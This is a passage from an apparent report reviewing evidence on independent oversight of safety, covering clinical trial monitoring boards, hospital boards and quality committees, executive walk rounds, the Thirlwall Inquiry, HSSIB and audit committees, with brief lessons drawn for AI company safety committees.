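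Some sponsors leave all the work of organising the monitoring board to the contract research organisation that runs the trial. Barbara Schneider of Advarra criticises this in *Advancing Safeguards for Innovative Clinical Research* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2024), because such a company has its own financial stake in the trial. Advarra sells services to these boards and would gain if sponsors took her advice. Her objection is still sound, since a company that hopes to run the sponsor's next trial is not independent of the sponsor.

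Only 8% of the members in CTTI's survey had received formal training for the role, and 20 of 49 organisers said that sponsors never offered it. Members need some training because interpreting unfinished results is unlike most medical research. A good cardiologist, for example, may never have had to decide whether a gap of 20 deaths between trial groups is a sign of harm or due to chance.

Members' contracts also had gaps. About two-thirds of members said their contracts typically mentioned independence from the sponsor, but only 46% said they covered pay for unscheduled meetings, and 43% said they covered work between meetings. These gaps could discourage a member from asking for an urgent meeting, when the board is most useful. Companies negotiate fees with members, while government sponsors set them.

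CTTI reports that DSMB members did not feel pressure to make a particular decision, and that any pressure came from other members. This is encouraging, but the survey may have missed members who clashed with a sponsor and no longer serve. It also didn't test whether the size of a fee affects what members recommend, and no study of payments to members seems to have done so.

CTTI's slides compare trials published in the same set of journals in 2000 and 2010. The share that mentioned a monitoring board rose from 18% (119 of 662) to 39% (322 of 816), and in *The New England Journal of Medicine* from 35% to 70%. Some of this increase may reflect better reporting rather than more boards. The articles rarely if ever explained what type of board a trial had or why it had one, so readers couldn't judge the board's independence.

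The US trial registry has more data, but it mostly records whether a trial had a board. Between 2007 and 2013, 25% of industry's mid-stage and late-stage trials had one, compared with 50% of other sponsors' trials. Among trials with a board, 21% ended early, compared with 12% of those without one. The boards can't be credited with the whole difference, because sponsors tend to set them up for large, dangerous or long trials, which have more reasons to end early. A trial can also stop because it runs out of money or patients.

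No study appears to show that more independent DSMBs make better decisions. The question is unusually hard to study because members' discussions often stay secret even after the trial. But researchers could hide a harm in simulated trial data and give the same data to boards with and without ties to the sponsor. They could then compare which boards noticed the harm and how soon. This would improve on the present lack of evidence, though it would show little about how real money affects real decisions.

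### The rules now

The FDA's nonbinding 2006 guidance was still the final version in September 2026, according to the FDA's listing. The 2024 draft would replace it. ICH adopted a new edition of its good-practice guideline in January 2025. That edition lets the sponsor decide whether to set up a board and, like the FDA's guidance, allows the board only to make recommendations.

The FDA's draft is stricter about ties and would have members avoid continuing financial relationships with the sponsor's direct competitors as well as with the sponsor. In 2006 the FDA said people with strong views on a treatment "may" not be the best members, but it now says they are usually not appropriate. It also strongly encourages sponsors to consider training new members before their first meeting.

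The draft's most useful addition may be its recommendation that the charter say how the sponsor can add or remove members or disband the board, and how it will explain its reasons to the FDA. Without such a clause, a sponsor could still remove the board members who see the results, even if it cannot see the results itself.

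## Hospital boards: which committees and members go with safer care

Unlike most research on IRBs and DSMBs, many studies of hospital boards measure what happens to patients.

### What a board can do about safety

Hospital boards affect safety indirectly, by setting goals, reviewing results, questioning executives about bad ones, and hiring, paying and dismissing the chief executive. Many boards follow results on a dashboard, a short report that may compare figures such as the infection rate with national averages. The full board also has to deal with budgets, buildings and mergers, but a board quality committee has time to study these figures closely and ask, for example, why patients on one ward fall twice as often as those on another.

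English hospital boards typically have 10 to 15 members, including both executives and non-executives, according to *How do hospital boards govern for quality improvement?* The non-executives, most of whom are outsiders, have to hold the executives to account while also working with them on strategy.

Lewellen, Phillips and Sertsios (2025) found in *Control Without Ownership* that US nonprofit hospitals had 14.5 directors on average. At large nonprofit hospital groups, about a fifth of directors were employees or had some other conflict of interest. The other, unaffiliated directors were rarely paid, and only 39% of them had worked in healthcare and 25% in a hospital. The Harvard physician Ashish Jha told The New York Times (2015) that most board members are community leaders who are there to help with fund-raising.

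### Quality committees and death rates

Joanna Jiang of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) and her colleagues did much of the early work on quality committees. They used surveys by the Governance Institute, an organisation that works with hospital boards. In the 2006 survey, which had 562 respondents, 61% of chief executives said their board had a quality committee. Hospitals with a quality committee had a death rate of 5.4% for six common conditions, compared with 6% at hospitals without one, according to AHRQ's *Hospital governing boards are actively engaged in quality oversight*.

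A second paper, *Board oversight of quality* (2009), combined chief executives' answers with official data on deaths and on how often patients received recommended care, such as aspirin after a heart attack. The table gives its results for 490 hospitals, as reported in a review by Parand, Dopson and colleagues, *The role of hospital managers in quality and patient safety* (2014). The mortality score combines death rates for several conditions, adjusted for how ill the patients were.

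| What the board does | Recommended care given (boards that do this v. boards that don't) | Mortality score (same comparison) |
|---|---|---|
| Has a quality committee | 83.8% v. 80.2% | 6.2 v. 7.9 |
| Sets strategic goals for quality | 82.8% v. 80.3% | 6.6 v. 7.9 |
| Helps set the hospital's quality agenda | 83.2% v. 80.9% | 6.4 v. 7.7 |
| Has an item on quality at board meetings | 83.2% v. 78.5% | 6.5 v. 8.6 |
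| Links executives' evaluations to quality and safety | 83.1% v. 80.4% | 6.6 v. 7.6 |
| Hears what staff did to correct problems after patients came to harm | 82.5% v. 81.8% | 7.0 v. 6.6 |
| Takes part in checking doctors' credentials | 82.8% v. 81.5% | 6.9 v. 6.9 |
| Introduces new members to quality issues | 82.9% v. 81.7% | 6.8 v. 7.0 |
| Educates members about quality | 82.8% v. 81.9% | 7.0 v. 6.9 |

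The differences in the first five rows were statistically significant, and those in the last four were not. Hospitals whose dashboards included national benchmarks also had better results.

These mortality gaps are too large for the boards alone to have caused. Hospitals with a quality committee had a mortality score 22% lower than the others, but their patients received recommended care only slightly more often (83.8% versus 80.2%). Even if that care halved a patient's risk of dying, the difference would reduce deaths by only about 3%. The committees might have improved care in ways that the 20 measures missed, but it seems more likely that hospitals with committees were better for other reasons or had patients at lower risk of dying.

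The first five gaps also add up to 7.4 points. If each were a separate effect, a hospital whose board did all five things would score 7.4 points lower than one whose board did none. The average score was only about 6.9, so the rows must largely describe the same hospitals. In the 2006 survey, 90% of boards with a quality committee set strategic goals for quality, compared with 68% of those without one, so researchers can't easily tell what the committee itself contributes.

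The last four rows make the research more credible. If chief executives of good hospitals simply claimed that their boards did everything, every row would show a benefit. The row on correcting problems may be misleading, though, because a hospital where more patients come to harm has more corrections to report, which could hide any good the reports do.

*Enhancing board oversight on quality of hospital care* (2012), the third paper, covers 445 not-for-profit hospitals and some practices that the earlier work had not examined. Results were better where the hospital had to publish its safety performance, where major new clinical programmes had to meet quality criteria, and where the board and the medical staff had as much say as management over what the board discussed about quality. The last finding bears somewhat on independence of information, because executives who control the agenda can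 keep an awkward subject off it. In the 2006 survey, only 42% of boards helped set the agenda for their discussions of quality.

### Boards that pay attention to safety

The time and attention a board gives to safety may matter even if having a committee does not. Jha and Epstein (2010), in *Hospital governance and the quality of care*, surveyed 722 board chairs and compared their answers with how often hospitals gave recommended care for three conditions. Parand and colleagues report that 63% of boards had quality on the agenda at every meeting, and 42% spent at least a fifth of their time on it. Both practices were more common at high-performing hospitals, as were dashboards and quality committees.

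O'Reilly (2009) reported that only 44% of the board chairs put quality among the top two criteria for judging their chief executive. Hospitals with better care were twice as likely to stress quality in these evaluations, according to The Incidental Economist's *Quality in the board room—not just the operating room—can save lives*.

Even 44% may overstate how much quality affects boards' decisions. Lewellen and colleagues examined tax filings from about 2,000 nonprofit hospitals between 2000 and 2018. Chief executives earned more when their hospital's finances improved, but the researchers found no relation between executives' pay and quality of care. Results for executives' departures were similar. Some boards may have rewarded quality without it showing in the averages, but these findings are a good reason not to rely on what board chairs say about their priorities.

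The evidence on training is mixed. Few of the chairs in Jha and Epstein's survey reported any formal training in quality, though such training was more common on the boards of high-performing hospitals. But the table above shows no clear benefit from educating members, possibly because "education" can mean anything from a serious course to a one-hour slide presentation.

Boards have to work through other people, so Tsai, Jha and colleagues (2015) also studied the managers who run hospital departments in *Hospital Board and Management Practices are Strongly Related to Hospital Performance*. They surveyed hospitals in the United States and England. The board questions covered how often members discussed quality, whether any of them had experience of it, and how they used data (Boivin, 2015, *Active Hospital Boards Linked to Better Clinical Outcomes*). Hospitals whose boards scored above the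 median had an average management score of 2.98, compared with 2.70 at the rest. Better-managed hospitals, in turn, provided better care.

In the study, a board score one standard deviation higher went with a management score about 0.3 standard deviations higher. If that is a simple correlation, differences between boards account for only about 9% of the variation in management scores. As Healthcare Finance News pointed out, the study also couldn't show whether boards influence managers or the reverse. Managers might influence boards because a well-run department can produce clear figures on infections, which give the board more to discuss. Relias Media therefore went too far in describing the effect of boards and chief executives as "proven and quantified".

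English research has been less encouraging. *Do hospital boards matter for better, safer, patient care?* (2017) used a questionnaire on which boards rate their own competence. Where boards rated themselves higher, staff had better opinions on some matters, including whether they could safely raise concerns about errors. But the links with overall measures of quality and safety were "largely inconsistent and non-significant". Boards may be poor judges of their own competence, or they may affect whether nurses feel able to report mistakes but have too little influence on death rates for researchers to detect.

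### Doctors on the board

The best data on who should sit on a hospital board come from England, where researchers have followed boards over several years. *Clinicians on the board* (Veronesi, Kirkpatrick and Vallascas, 2013) used 240 annual records from 2006 to 2009, covering hospital trusts (hospitals or groups of hospitals with their own board). It compared the share of directors who had trained as doctors with the regulator's quality rating, from 1 (weak) to 4 (excellent).

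When the share of board members who were doctors rose from 8% to 18%, the estimated chance of a top rating rose from 22.8% to 30.2%. On a typical board of about 12 people, that is roughly a change from one doctor to two. Nurses and other health professionals had no clear effect on the ratings, perhaps because doctors have more influence in hospitals.

The ratings relied heavily on hospitals' assessments of themselves, so the team also looked at mortality, using the ratio of a hospital's deaths to the number expected for its patients. A ratio of 100 means as many deaths as expected. In their model, having a second doctor on the board is associated with a ratio about six points lower. That is a large difference for one additional board member, so some of it probably has another cause.

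Veronesi and colleagues tried to rule out the possibility that doctors prefer to join the boards of successful hospitals. They compared each board with its hospital's rating a year later and still found a benefit. But a hospital that is excellent one year is often excellent the next, so the doctors may still have joined because it was already good.

The team also used the size of the population served and whether the chief executive was a clinician to predict the share of doctors on each board, then used the predicted share in place of the real one. This works only if those two facts affect quality solely by changing the share of doctors on the board. A chief executive with medical training could improve care in other ways.

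*Doctors in leadership roles* (Kirkpatrick, Altanlar and Veronesi, 2023) used better methods to study senior management teams, which include the board and the managers who report directly to it. It drew on 642 annual records from 2013 to 2017. Hospitals with more than one doctor on the team had better patient experience scores and fewer infections with *Clostridium difficile*, a bacterium that spreads easily in hospitals. Each difference was enough to move an average hospital up about 15 places in a ranking of 100.

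The researchers adjusted for the trusts' size, the difficulty of their cases and their earlier results, among other things, but not for their finances. A trust with more money could afford both more doctors in management and more cleaners. The comparison group was small, with only about 100 records from trusts that had one doctor or none on the team. The method uses earlier years' figures to separate cause from effect, but in one of the two infection models those figures failed a standard test of their suitability (p = 0.02).

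Ge Bai and Ranjani Krishnan (2015) also found better care in US hospitals with medical leadership, according to the review *Do health-care institutions perform better under leaders with medical or non-medical backgrounds?* But the same review lists a study that found no difference in deaths or patients' experience. Kirkpatrick and colleagues note that an earlier review by Clay-Williams and colleagues called the evidence for putting doctors on boards "modest" and rated only two of 16 quantitative studies as good. The study by Kirkpatrick and colleagues came later and is stronger than most of those 16.

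In *Business Experts on Public Sector Boards*, Kirkpatrick, Vallascas and Veronesi found that business experts on English public boards improved financial management and efficiency but had no effect on the quality of services. This makes the findings on doctors more believable, because if good hospitals simply attracted impressive people of every kind, business experts should have been associated with better care too.

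### Insiders and outsiders

Most of the clinicians in the 2013 study held executive posts on their boards, such as medical director, so they were employees of the hospitals they oversaw. Boards with more clinicians did better. The doctors' knowledge of medicine is a more likely explanation than their employment, but the study didn't compare them with doctors from outside the hospital.

Veronesi and colleagues found no significant link between the share of non-executive directors and either ratings or mortality. This is weak evidence against independence, because English boards are so similar. Non-executives held 51% of the seats on average, and most boards were within about six percentage points of that. The results suggest that adding ten percentage points of non-executives would leave the mortality ratio almost unchanged, with a margin of error of about four points either way. An important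 effect could easily fall within that range, and the study couldn't show what would happen on a board with hardly any insiders.

American boards vary more, but research on them has often measured money instead of safety. Brickley, Van Horn and Wedig studied 308 nonprofit hospitals between 1998 and 2002 and found that chief executives earned more where insiders had a larger presence on the board, according to a summary by Lewellen and colleagues. Insiders may have been generous to their boss, or hospitals that were harder to run may have needed both higher pay and more insiders. *Does the Hospital Board Need a Doctor?*, which uses data from 1985 to 1988, found better operating margins where doctors from the hospital's own medical staff sat on the board.

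Nonprofit hospital groups also have more employees on their boards than for-profit ones, and their outside directors have less experience of healthcare. Lewellen and colleagues think these boards are probably worse at monitoring management. But nonprofit hospitals did better than for-profit ones on an index of deaths, readmissions and patient satisfaction. This may not be because of their boards, since a hospital without shareholders has less reason to cut corners. Still, these figures give little support to the idea that having fewer insiders on the board makes a hospital safer.

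Doctors on a board can have their own conflicts of interest. Veronesi and colleagues cite a study of five cancer network boards on which some doctors mainly promoted their own specialties. A surgeon may be the only director who understands why operations are going wrong, but may also be a friend of the surgeon performing them. A surgeon from outside the hospital would not have that conflict, and a hospital could find one more easily than an AI company could find an outside expert on its newest model.

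### Whether boards cause safer care

Nearly all of this research has the same weakness as the earlier example of invented hospitals, where hospital size alone made quality committees appear to save lives. Parand and colleagues found 19 studies of what managers and boards do about quality. All but one looked at a single point in time, only five used objective measures of care or its results, and only one reported adequate controls for other differences between hospitals. Millar, Mannion and colleagues (2013) reviewed 122 papers, many of them one-time American surveys, and called the field "relatively inchoate".

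Another problem with the surveys is that, in Jiang's studies, chief executives described the boards that employ them. They are unlikely to be wrong about whether a quality committee exists, so the result for committees is still fairly reliable on this point. Their answers about how involved the board is are more doubtful, since a chief executive who is proud of the hospital may also flatter its board. The data on deaths at least came from official records, so the same person did not report on both the board and the deaths.

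Mortality is also an uncertain guide to how good a hospital is. *What is the empirical evidence that hospitals with higher-risk adjusted mortality rates provide poorer quality care?*, a systematic review, concluded that the link between mortality and quality of care was "largely unreliable", even after adjusting for patients' illnesses. Random errors in the measure make a useful board harder to detect. But if some hospitals' patients are healthier in ways the adjustment misses, their boards will look better than they are. Quality committees will look worse than they are if hospitals tend to set them up after a scandal, while death rates are still high.

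A regulator could test whether quality committees make care safer by requiring every hospital to have one and choosing at random which hospitals start first. After two years, researchers could compare the early group with the hospitals still waiting. Infections or medication errors would be a better measure than deaths, because a committee can affect them more directly.

So far, the case for good data and regular attention to safety rests on many studies that mostly agree but are individually weak. The case for members with relevant expertise rests on fewer studies, but some of them followed the same hospitals for years. There is hardly any evidence on whether members' independence of affiliation makes patients more or less safe. A hospital could still have good reasons to want outsiders, such as keeping executives' pay in check, but it shouldn't expect them to make care safer if they rarely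 discuss safety and can't interpret the data.

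## Deciding what part executives play

A nurse who tells a hospital's chief executive that the wheel locks on a ward's beds don't work may see them repaired within days. If she thinks the chief executive's staffing cuts are putting patients at risk, she may prefer to say so when the chief executive isn't in the room. A safety committee needs to hear about both kinds of problem, so it has to decide when executives should be present and what they should do there.

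An executive can have any of four roles. A voting member helps make the committee's decisions. A witness answers the committee's questions and then leaves. A fixer takes responsibility for solving a problem, which may mean finding money or ordering another department to change how it works. A final decision-maker chooses whether to follow the committee's advice. One person can have several of these roles. A chief executive might vote on a recommendation and then decide whether to accept it.

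### Sending executives to the wards

The best experiments on executives and safety are about executives who try to fix problems. In executive safety rounds, senior managers visit a ward, ask the staff about hazards and try to get those hazards removed. At least 200 American hospitals had tried these rounds by 2005, when there was hardly any evidence on whether they worked.

Thomas, Sexton and colleagues (2005), in *The effect of executive walk rounds on nurse safety climate attitudes*, tested walk rounds at the 711-bed Memorial Hermann Hospital. They divided the hospital into 23 units and randomly chose 11 to receive visits. Six vice-presidents and assistant vice-presidents visited units they supervised about once every four weeks, three times in all. They spent 30 to 60 minutes on each visit asking about near misses, recent injuries and what might cause the next injury. They promised to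 keep comments confidential and not to hold anyone accountable for voicing a concern.

Staff raised 12 broad problems, including faulty beds, illegible drug orders and junior doctors who needed closer supervision. The hospital dealt with eight of them before the researchers surveyed staff again. The survey measured safety climate, meaning staff's opinions of how seriously the hospital takes safety, on a 100-point scale. Nurses averaged 78.33 in the visited units and 77.93 in the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.854). The researchers also found no effect on the other staff they surveyed, who did not include doctors.

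The paper nevertheless concludes that the rounds improve the attitudes of nurses who take part. In the visited units, 85 nurses who had attended a session averaged 81.01, compared with 74.88 for 198 nurses in the other units who had not. But attendance was not randomly assigned. The visits took place only during the day, and nurses could skip them if they were busy or thought the exercise was pointless.

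The published averages also suggest that the rounds did not cause much of this gap. If those 198 nurses averaged 74.88 and all the nurses in the unvisited units averaged 77.93, the remaining 140 or so must have averaged about 82. Some of them had attended a session while working in another unit, but others weren't sure whether they had attended or didn't answer the question. Excluding all of them made the unvisited units look worse than they were.

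The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Only about a third of the nurses surveyed in the visited units said they had attended, so if attending raised a nurse's score by six points, the average for those units would have risen by only two points.

A larger trial had a worse result. *The Effectiveness of Management-By-Walking-Around* (Tucker and Singer, 2013) randomly selected 92 American hospitals, then 24 of those for an 18-month programme. Groups of senior managers, such as the chief executive and the chief nursing officer, each spent 30 minutes to two hours watching people work in one area, such as the intensive care unit. Managers and staff then met to decide which problems to tackle. Because only the nurses who attended had seemed to benefit in the earlier trial, the programme also included larger meetings where staff could raise concerns. Half the areas held one, but did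 no better than the rest.

Before and after the programme, nurses rated on a five-point scale whether quality and safety were improving. The average rating fell from 3.78 to 3.69 in 56 work areas at the hospitals that completed the programme, and stayed at about 3.8 in 138 areas at the comparison hospitals. After adjusting for hospital size and other differences, Tucker and Singer estimated that the programme lowered the rating by 0.17 points.

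The evidence that the programme did harm is weaker than the evidence that it failed to help. The margin of error for the estimated harm runs from about 0.01 to 0.33 points, and the unadjusted gap was only about 0.09. Twenty of the 68 comparison hospitals never completed the second survey, and only 39% of staff answered it. The ratings are also opinions, and the hospitals would not share their records of safety incidents. Public data on deaths and readmissions showed no clear effect.

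### What made the visits help or hurt

Tucker and Singer think managers raised hopes and then disappointed them. On average, staff and managers identified 19 problems in each area and the hospital acted on 11. They compared how each area had handled its problems to find out why some did better.

| Difference between work areas | Associated change in nurses' rating | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
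| Easy problems made up 10 percentage points more of those solved | +0.10 | Yes |
| Senior managers were responsible for 10 points more of the problems | +0.08 | Yes |
| The area solved 10 points more of its most serious problems | −0.02 | No |
| The area solved 10 points more of all its problems | +0.01 | No |
| One more visit | −0.04 | Borderline |

The paper's text gives much larger gains, 26% for easy problems and 21% for senior managers' responsibility. These figures seem to come from treating an increase of about 25 percentage points as one from zero to 100%.

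Tucker and Singer conclude that senior managers help by getting things done and that their presence alone is not enough. The last row of the table supports this, since extra visits did no good. But solving a larger share of problems made no clear difference either, which counts against their explanation. The finding on serious problems shows little, because the work areas had solved 88% of these on average and differed little from one another. The researchers also did not assign any of these approaches at random, so hospitals whose executives take responsibility for problems may simply be better run. The result for easy problems comes from only 24 work areas at eight hospitals.

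The individual cases show how an executive can help or get in the way. At one hospital, a nurse almost gave a patient the wrong drug because two similar ones were next to each other in a dispensing cabinet. She told the chief nursing officer, and a pharmacist came straight away to rearrange the drawer. At another, 13 of the 22 problems on the list came from managers' own checks on staff, such as whether they washed their hands, and nine of the solutions were to "educate staff". Nurses there had been invited to discuss safety but were inspected instead, and their rating fell from 2.9 to 1.9.

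A third hospital made staff wait for a patient safety committee to review each problem before anyone could work on it. Its safety officer said that unresolved concerns became "a bone of contention", and the rating in its emergency department fell from 4.3 to 2.0. On average only about five nurses per area answered the survey, so much of this fall may be due to chance. Still, a committee that insists on approving every small fix will delay fixes that nobody opposes.

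Neither trial tested whether executives' presence kept people quiet. The areas in Tucker and Singer's programme reported 1,245 problems, so staff were willing to tell executives about some things. But most of the published examples concern problems like equipment, cramped rooms and slow laboratory results, which are unlikely to embarrass an executive. In Thomas's survey, about one in five of the nurses who had not attended a session disagreed with the statement that management never knowingly compromises safety for productivity, and it would take some courage to say so to a vice-president on a scheduled visit.

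AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, still says that executives can improve safety through direct contact with front-line workers. This is too optimistic as a general claim, since neither trial found an average benefit. Some of the more favourable evidence is also incomplete. Tucker and Singer describe an earlier programme that only two of its seven hospitals kept going for three years. Those two reported better safety climates, but the other five have no published results.

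### Chief executives and quality of care

Surveys covering many more hospitals are more favourable to executives, though they can't separate cause from effect. *Promoting clinical involvement in hospital quality improvement efforts* (Weiner, Shortell and Alexander, 1997) combined a 1989 survey of hospital boards with a 1993 survey of quality programmes, covering 2,193 hospitals. Doctors and clinical departments took more part in quality work where top managers and boards took a lead on it.

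This is plausible, because a head of surgery would find it harder to ignore a chief executive than a quality officer. But enthusiastic doctors may also have got their chief executives involved, and the study measured participation in quality programmes, not the safety of care. It also found more participation where doctors on the hospital's active staff were involved in governance, and less where "physicians-at-large" were. If that term means doctors from outside the active staff, doctors on the active staff seem to have been better at getting their colleagues to take part.

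Vaughn and colleagues (2006) surveyed 413 hospitals and used a quality score based on patients' deaths, illness and medical complications. According to Parand and colleagues, scores were better where the board tied executives' pay partly to quality, received formal reports on it, spent more than a quarter of its time on it, and worked closely with medical staff on quality strategy. In most of these practices, the board is checking executives' performance. Contact with medical staff also gives directors a source of information besides the executives.

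The finding on pay needs some caution, because the tax filings described earlier showed no relation between chief executives' pay and quality of care. An executive whose bonus depends on a low infection rate also has a reason to prefer a low count, so someone else should count the infections.

The other research is divided. In Parand and colleagues' review, six papers suggested that managers' involvement was good for quality and six suggested that it made little difference or did harm, with some papers reporting both. In a survey of senior managers at 63 hospitals, 96.6% named senior management's support as the main thing that made a programme for elderly patients possible. That figure deserves some scepticism because the managers were describing their own importance. Interviews with 86 people at 14 hospitals indicated that a committed chief executive could help prevent infections but wasn't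 always necessary if other leaders were committed.

Chief executives may also know less about quality than their position suggests. In a study of 30 hospitals, they rated their own familiarity with quality improvement at 2.7 out of 10. They can use their budget and their power to give orders to support a safety committee without having a vote on it.

### When a hospital investigates itself

When a patient is seriously harmed, the hospital usually has to investigate, and its executives' own decisions may have contributed to the harm. In *Getting Boards on Board*, Conway (2008) still recommended, as part of a national safety campaign, that each chief executive personally investigate a serious injury, interview the patient, family and staff, and then present the case to the board for at least an hour.

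This could teach a chief executive a lot about the hospital, but it also lets the person with perhaps the most to lose decide what the board hears. Conway's suggestion that the patient and family attend the meeting is a valuable safeguard, because they can contradict the chief executive without risking their jobs. He also describes a board quality committee meeting at a Texas hospital group, where managers explained how they would stop a problem from happening again. A lay member objected that the plan wasn't reliable enough and pressed them for a better one. Executives are useful witnesses when somebody questions them like this, although Conway was giving advice and had not tested whether following it reduced harm.

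Events at the Countess of Chester Hospital in England show how badly things can go wrong when executives control an investigation. Courts convicted Lucy Letby, a nurse on the hospital's neonatal unit, of murdering and attempting to murder babies there. The Thirlwall Inquiry's *The Report*, published in September 2026, examines how the hospital handled events between 2015 and 2018. The inquiry found "a complete failure" to protect babies even though doctors had repeatedly raised concerns, according to *'Complete failure' to protect babies from killer nurse Lucy Letby, inquiry finds* (Pilling, Barlow and Payne, 2026). Earlier action could have saved some of the babies from death or harm.

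According to Ham (2026), in *The strange omission in the Thirwall inquiry report*, the inquiry found that the chief executive, the medical director and the nursing director had obstructed a police investigation, had not taken the consultants' concerns seriously and had acted to protect the hospital's reputation. It also accused the chief executive of "spin" and the medical director of trying to control the narrative. A board that depended on these three people for information would have had little chance of learning how worried the doctors were. Ham complains that the inquiry neglected the board's own part in the failure, which matters because board members can ask to hear from the doctors directly.

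The chief executive had trained as a nurse, so all three executives had clinical backgrounds. Medical knowledge on a board may be valuable, as the English studies of doctors suggest, but it did not make these executives listen. Hospitals whose executives investigate problems properly don't become the subject of public inquiries, so this one extreme case can't show how often executives suppress a concern. It does show how much damage they can do if the board hears from nobody else.

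Not all of the failure came from self-interest. Rosie Benneyworth, interim chief executive of England's national safety investigator, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), says the inquiry concluded that some errors might have been avoided if staff had received effective training in investigation (Taylor, 2026, *Response to the publication of the Thirlwall Inquiry report*). She also notes that staff at Chester feared disciplinary action for raising concerns. Replacing a biased investigator would not help much if the new one was untrained or if witnesses were still afraid to talk.

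### A separate investigator

HSSIB investigates safety problems across the National Health Service in England, and in private healthcare where the lessons could help the NHS. It is not part of any hospital, and a legal "safe space" protects what people tell its investigators. It is not fully independent, because it is sponsored by the Department of Health and Social Care, which is responsible for the NHS. HSSIB's board has a chair, five non-executive directors and three executives, according to *Our Board*.

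The government planned to abolish the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) and give its work to the Care Quality Commission, which regulates and inspects hospitals. Patient Safety Learning's *Proposals to transfer the Health Services Safety Investigations Body functions* (2026) describes the objections of a network of patient safety managers. They foresaw a conflict of interest between investigating and regulating, and feared that staff would be less open with investigators who worked for the regulator. Ministers dropped the plan in October 2026, and the Department of Health and Social Care's *Health Bill* (2026), a fact sheet on the legislation, now says that HSSIB will keep its current legal status. The managers' argument is sensible, but it was a prediction about how staff would behave, and it was never tested because the merger did not happen.

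It is harder to say whether HSSIB has made patients safer. Benneyworth herself says that too many recommendations from inquiries, investigations and reviews are not properly tracked or carried out. An outside investigator can establish what went wrong without protecting the hospital's managers, but those managers usually have to make the changes. Because hospitals will keep investigating many incidents themselves, HSSIB may do as much good by training their investigators as by carrying out its own investigations. It calls this training a priority for the coming year.

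### A rule for each role

Executives are most useful for fixing problems. A committee should assign each significant problem to a named senior manager with a deadline, and make sure that whoever raised it hears what happened. Small repairs should not have to wait for the committee. If an engineer at an AI company reports that a monitoring tool is missing some of a model's actions, the head of engineering can assign people to repair it that day. Tucker and Singer's results support giving senior managers this responsibility, but they show only a correlation. The deadline and the exemption for small repairs are based mostly on common sense.

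Executives should attend as witnesses who explain their plans, answer questions and leave before the committee discusses what it has heard. The committee should set its own agenda and regularly meet staff with no executive present. Boards that monitor drug trials already divide their meetings into open and closed sessions in this way. Applying the practice to executives is an inference from those boards and from the events at Chester, because neither trial of safety rounds compared what staff said with and without executives in the room.

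Executives should not vote on their own projects, or on whether the company may do something they are personally pushing for. For a chief executive, that would cover nearly every major release, so it is simpler for the chief executive not to be a member. Sam Altman, for example, left OpenAI's safety committee in 2024. The rule also has to cover people who report to the chief executive. On a committee of seven, a chief executive and three subordinates have a majority, and without the chief executive the subordinates still have half the votes. The argument for this rule rests on conflicts of interest rather than measured harm, and the English research on hospital boards found no clear link between executives' share of the seats and patients' safety.

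An executive who makes the final decision should be allowed to be stricter than the committee but not more lenient. American universities already work this way with their IRBs. If a company won't accept that limit, the executive should at least have to give the full board written reasons before going against the committee's advice. No trial in the research described here has compared these arrangements, so the choice depends on whether it would be worse to be too strict or too lenient.

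An executive whose own conduct is in question should give evidence and have no other part in the investigation. Someone else should decide whether to open it, choose the investigators and send their findings to the board.

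## When outsiders know too little

A safety committee that keeps executives out of its votes still gets most of its information from them. Executives may share less if they expect the committee to use the information against them. So replacing friendly insiders with strict outsiders can lead to worse decisions.

### Why a chief executive might keep quiet

In *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, Adams and Ferreira (2007) made this argument about company boards, which both advise and monitor the chief executive. A board that knows more gives better advice, but it can also see more problems and step in. An independent board is more likely to step in, so the chief executive has more reason to hide things from it. Adams and Ferreira conclude that a board friendly to management can sometimes be better.

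Their model is more elaborate, but a stripped-down version needs only three quantities. Suppose the chief executive gains *A* from the board's advice on a project, loses *L* if the board takes the decision away, and expects a fully informed board to do that with probability *p*. Sharing information is worthwhile for the chief executive only if

A > p × L

Suppose a chief executive gains 2 from the board's advice and loses 10 if the board takes control. With a friendly board that would step in 10% of the time, the expected loss is 1, so the chief executive shares information. With a strict board that would step in 50% of the time, the expected loss is 5, so the chief executive says as little as possible. The strict board is five times as willing to stop a bad project but may never find out that the project is bad.

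This argument shows that independence can backfire, but not how often it does. It also depends on the chief executive being able to choose what the board sees. An auditor with direct access to the records doesn't need to be on friendly terms with the chief executive to find out what is in them.

An AI safety committee probably has a harder time getting information than an ordinary board, because its main job is to check the company's work and it has less useful advice to offer. It would be better to stop executives from controlling what the committee learns than to make the committee friendlier, since members who don't want to upset anyone may do nothing about a danger they hear about.

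### Audit committees and manipulated profits

On most company boards, the closest equivalent to a safety committee is the audit committee, which checks the accounts with the outside auditors. After accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires every audit committee at a listed company to consist entirely of independent directors. Enron had collapsed even though 11 of its 14 directors counted as independent, according to *The Puzzle of Independent Directors* (Tung, 2011).

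Researchers can't see directly whether managers have manipulated a company's profits, so they look for unusual accruals. An accrual is an entry that records income or a cost at a different time from the payment, such as a sale the customer hasn't paid for yet. Accruals are a normal part of accounting, but managers can also use them to move profit from one year to another.

April Klein of New York University estimated each company's normal accruals from its sales growth and its property and equipment, based on other companies in the same industry. She counted any difference from that estimate as abnormal, whether it raised or lowered profits. If she estimated a company's accruals at −4% of its assets and they were actually +1%, the abnormal part was 5% of assets. The measure is rough, because a company can have an unusual year without cheating.

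Klein (2002), in *Audit committee, board of director characteristics, and earnings management*, found larger abnormal accruals at companies with less independent boards and audit committees. Abnormal accruals also rose sharply when independence fell. The effects were strongest where outsiders were a minority.

Klein (2000), a draft of the same paper, gives more detail on how many outsiders are enough. It used 687 annual records of large American companies from the early 1990s. In about 87% of them, independent directors had a majority on the audit committee, and in 43% they held every seat. Manipulation seemed more common where they lacked a majority, but it was no less common at companies with fully independent committees than at the rest.

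The evidence that outsiders should have a majority is rather fragile. Only about 90 records came from companies below the 50% cutoff, and in the draft's simplest comparisons the link disappeared when Klein moved the cutoff to 40% or 60%. A 50% threshold is still plausible, because a majority can win votes.

Klein also found less manipulation when the audit committee included a director who did not work for the company but owned or represented at least 5% of its shares. Such a director has a strong reason to find out whether the profits are real. However, only about 2% of the records were of companies with such a director on the committee. A large shareholder in an AI company might also care more about how soon a model goes on sale than about whether it is safe.

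Romano (2005) reviewed 16 studies of audit committees in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance*. Ten found that making the committee fully independent improved neither the company's performance nor the honesty of its accounts. One had inconsistent results, and five found a benefit, although Romano considered three of those too flawed to rely on.

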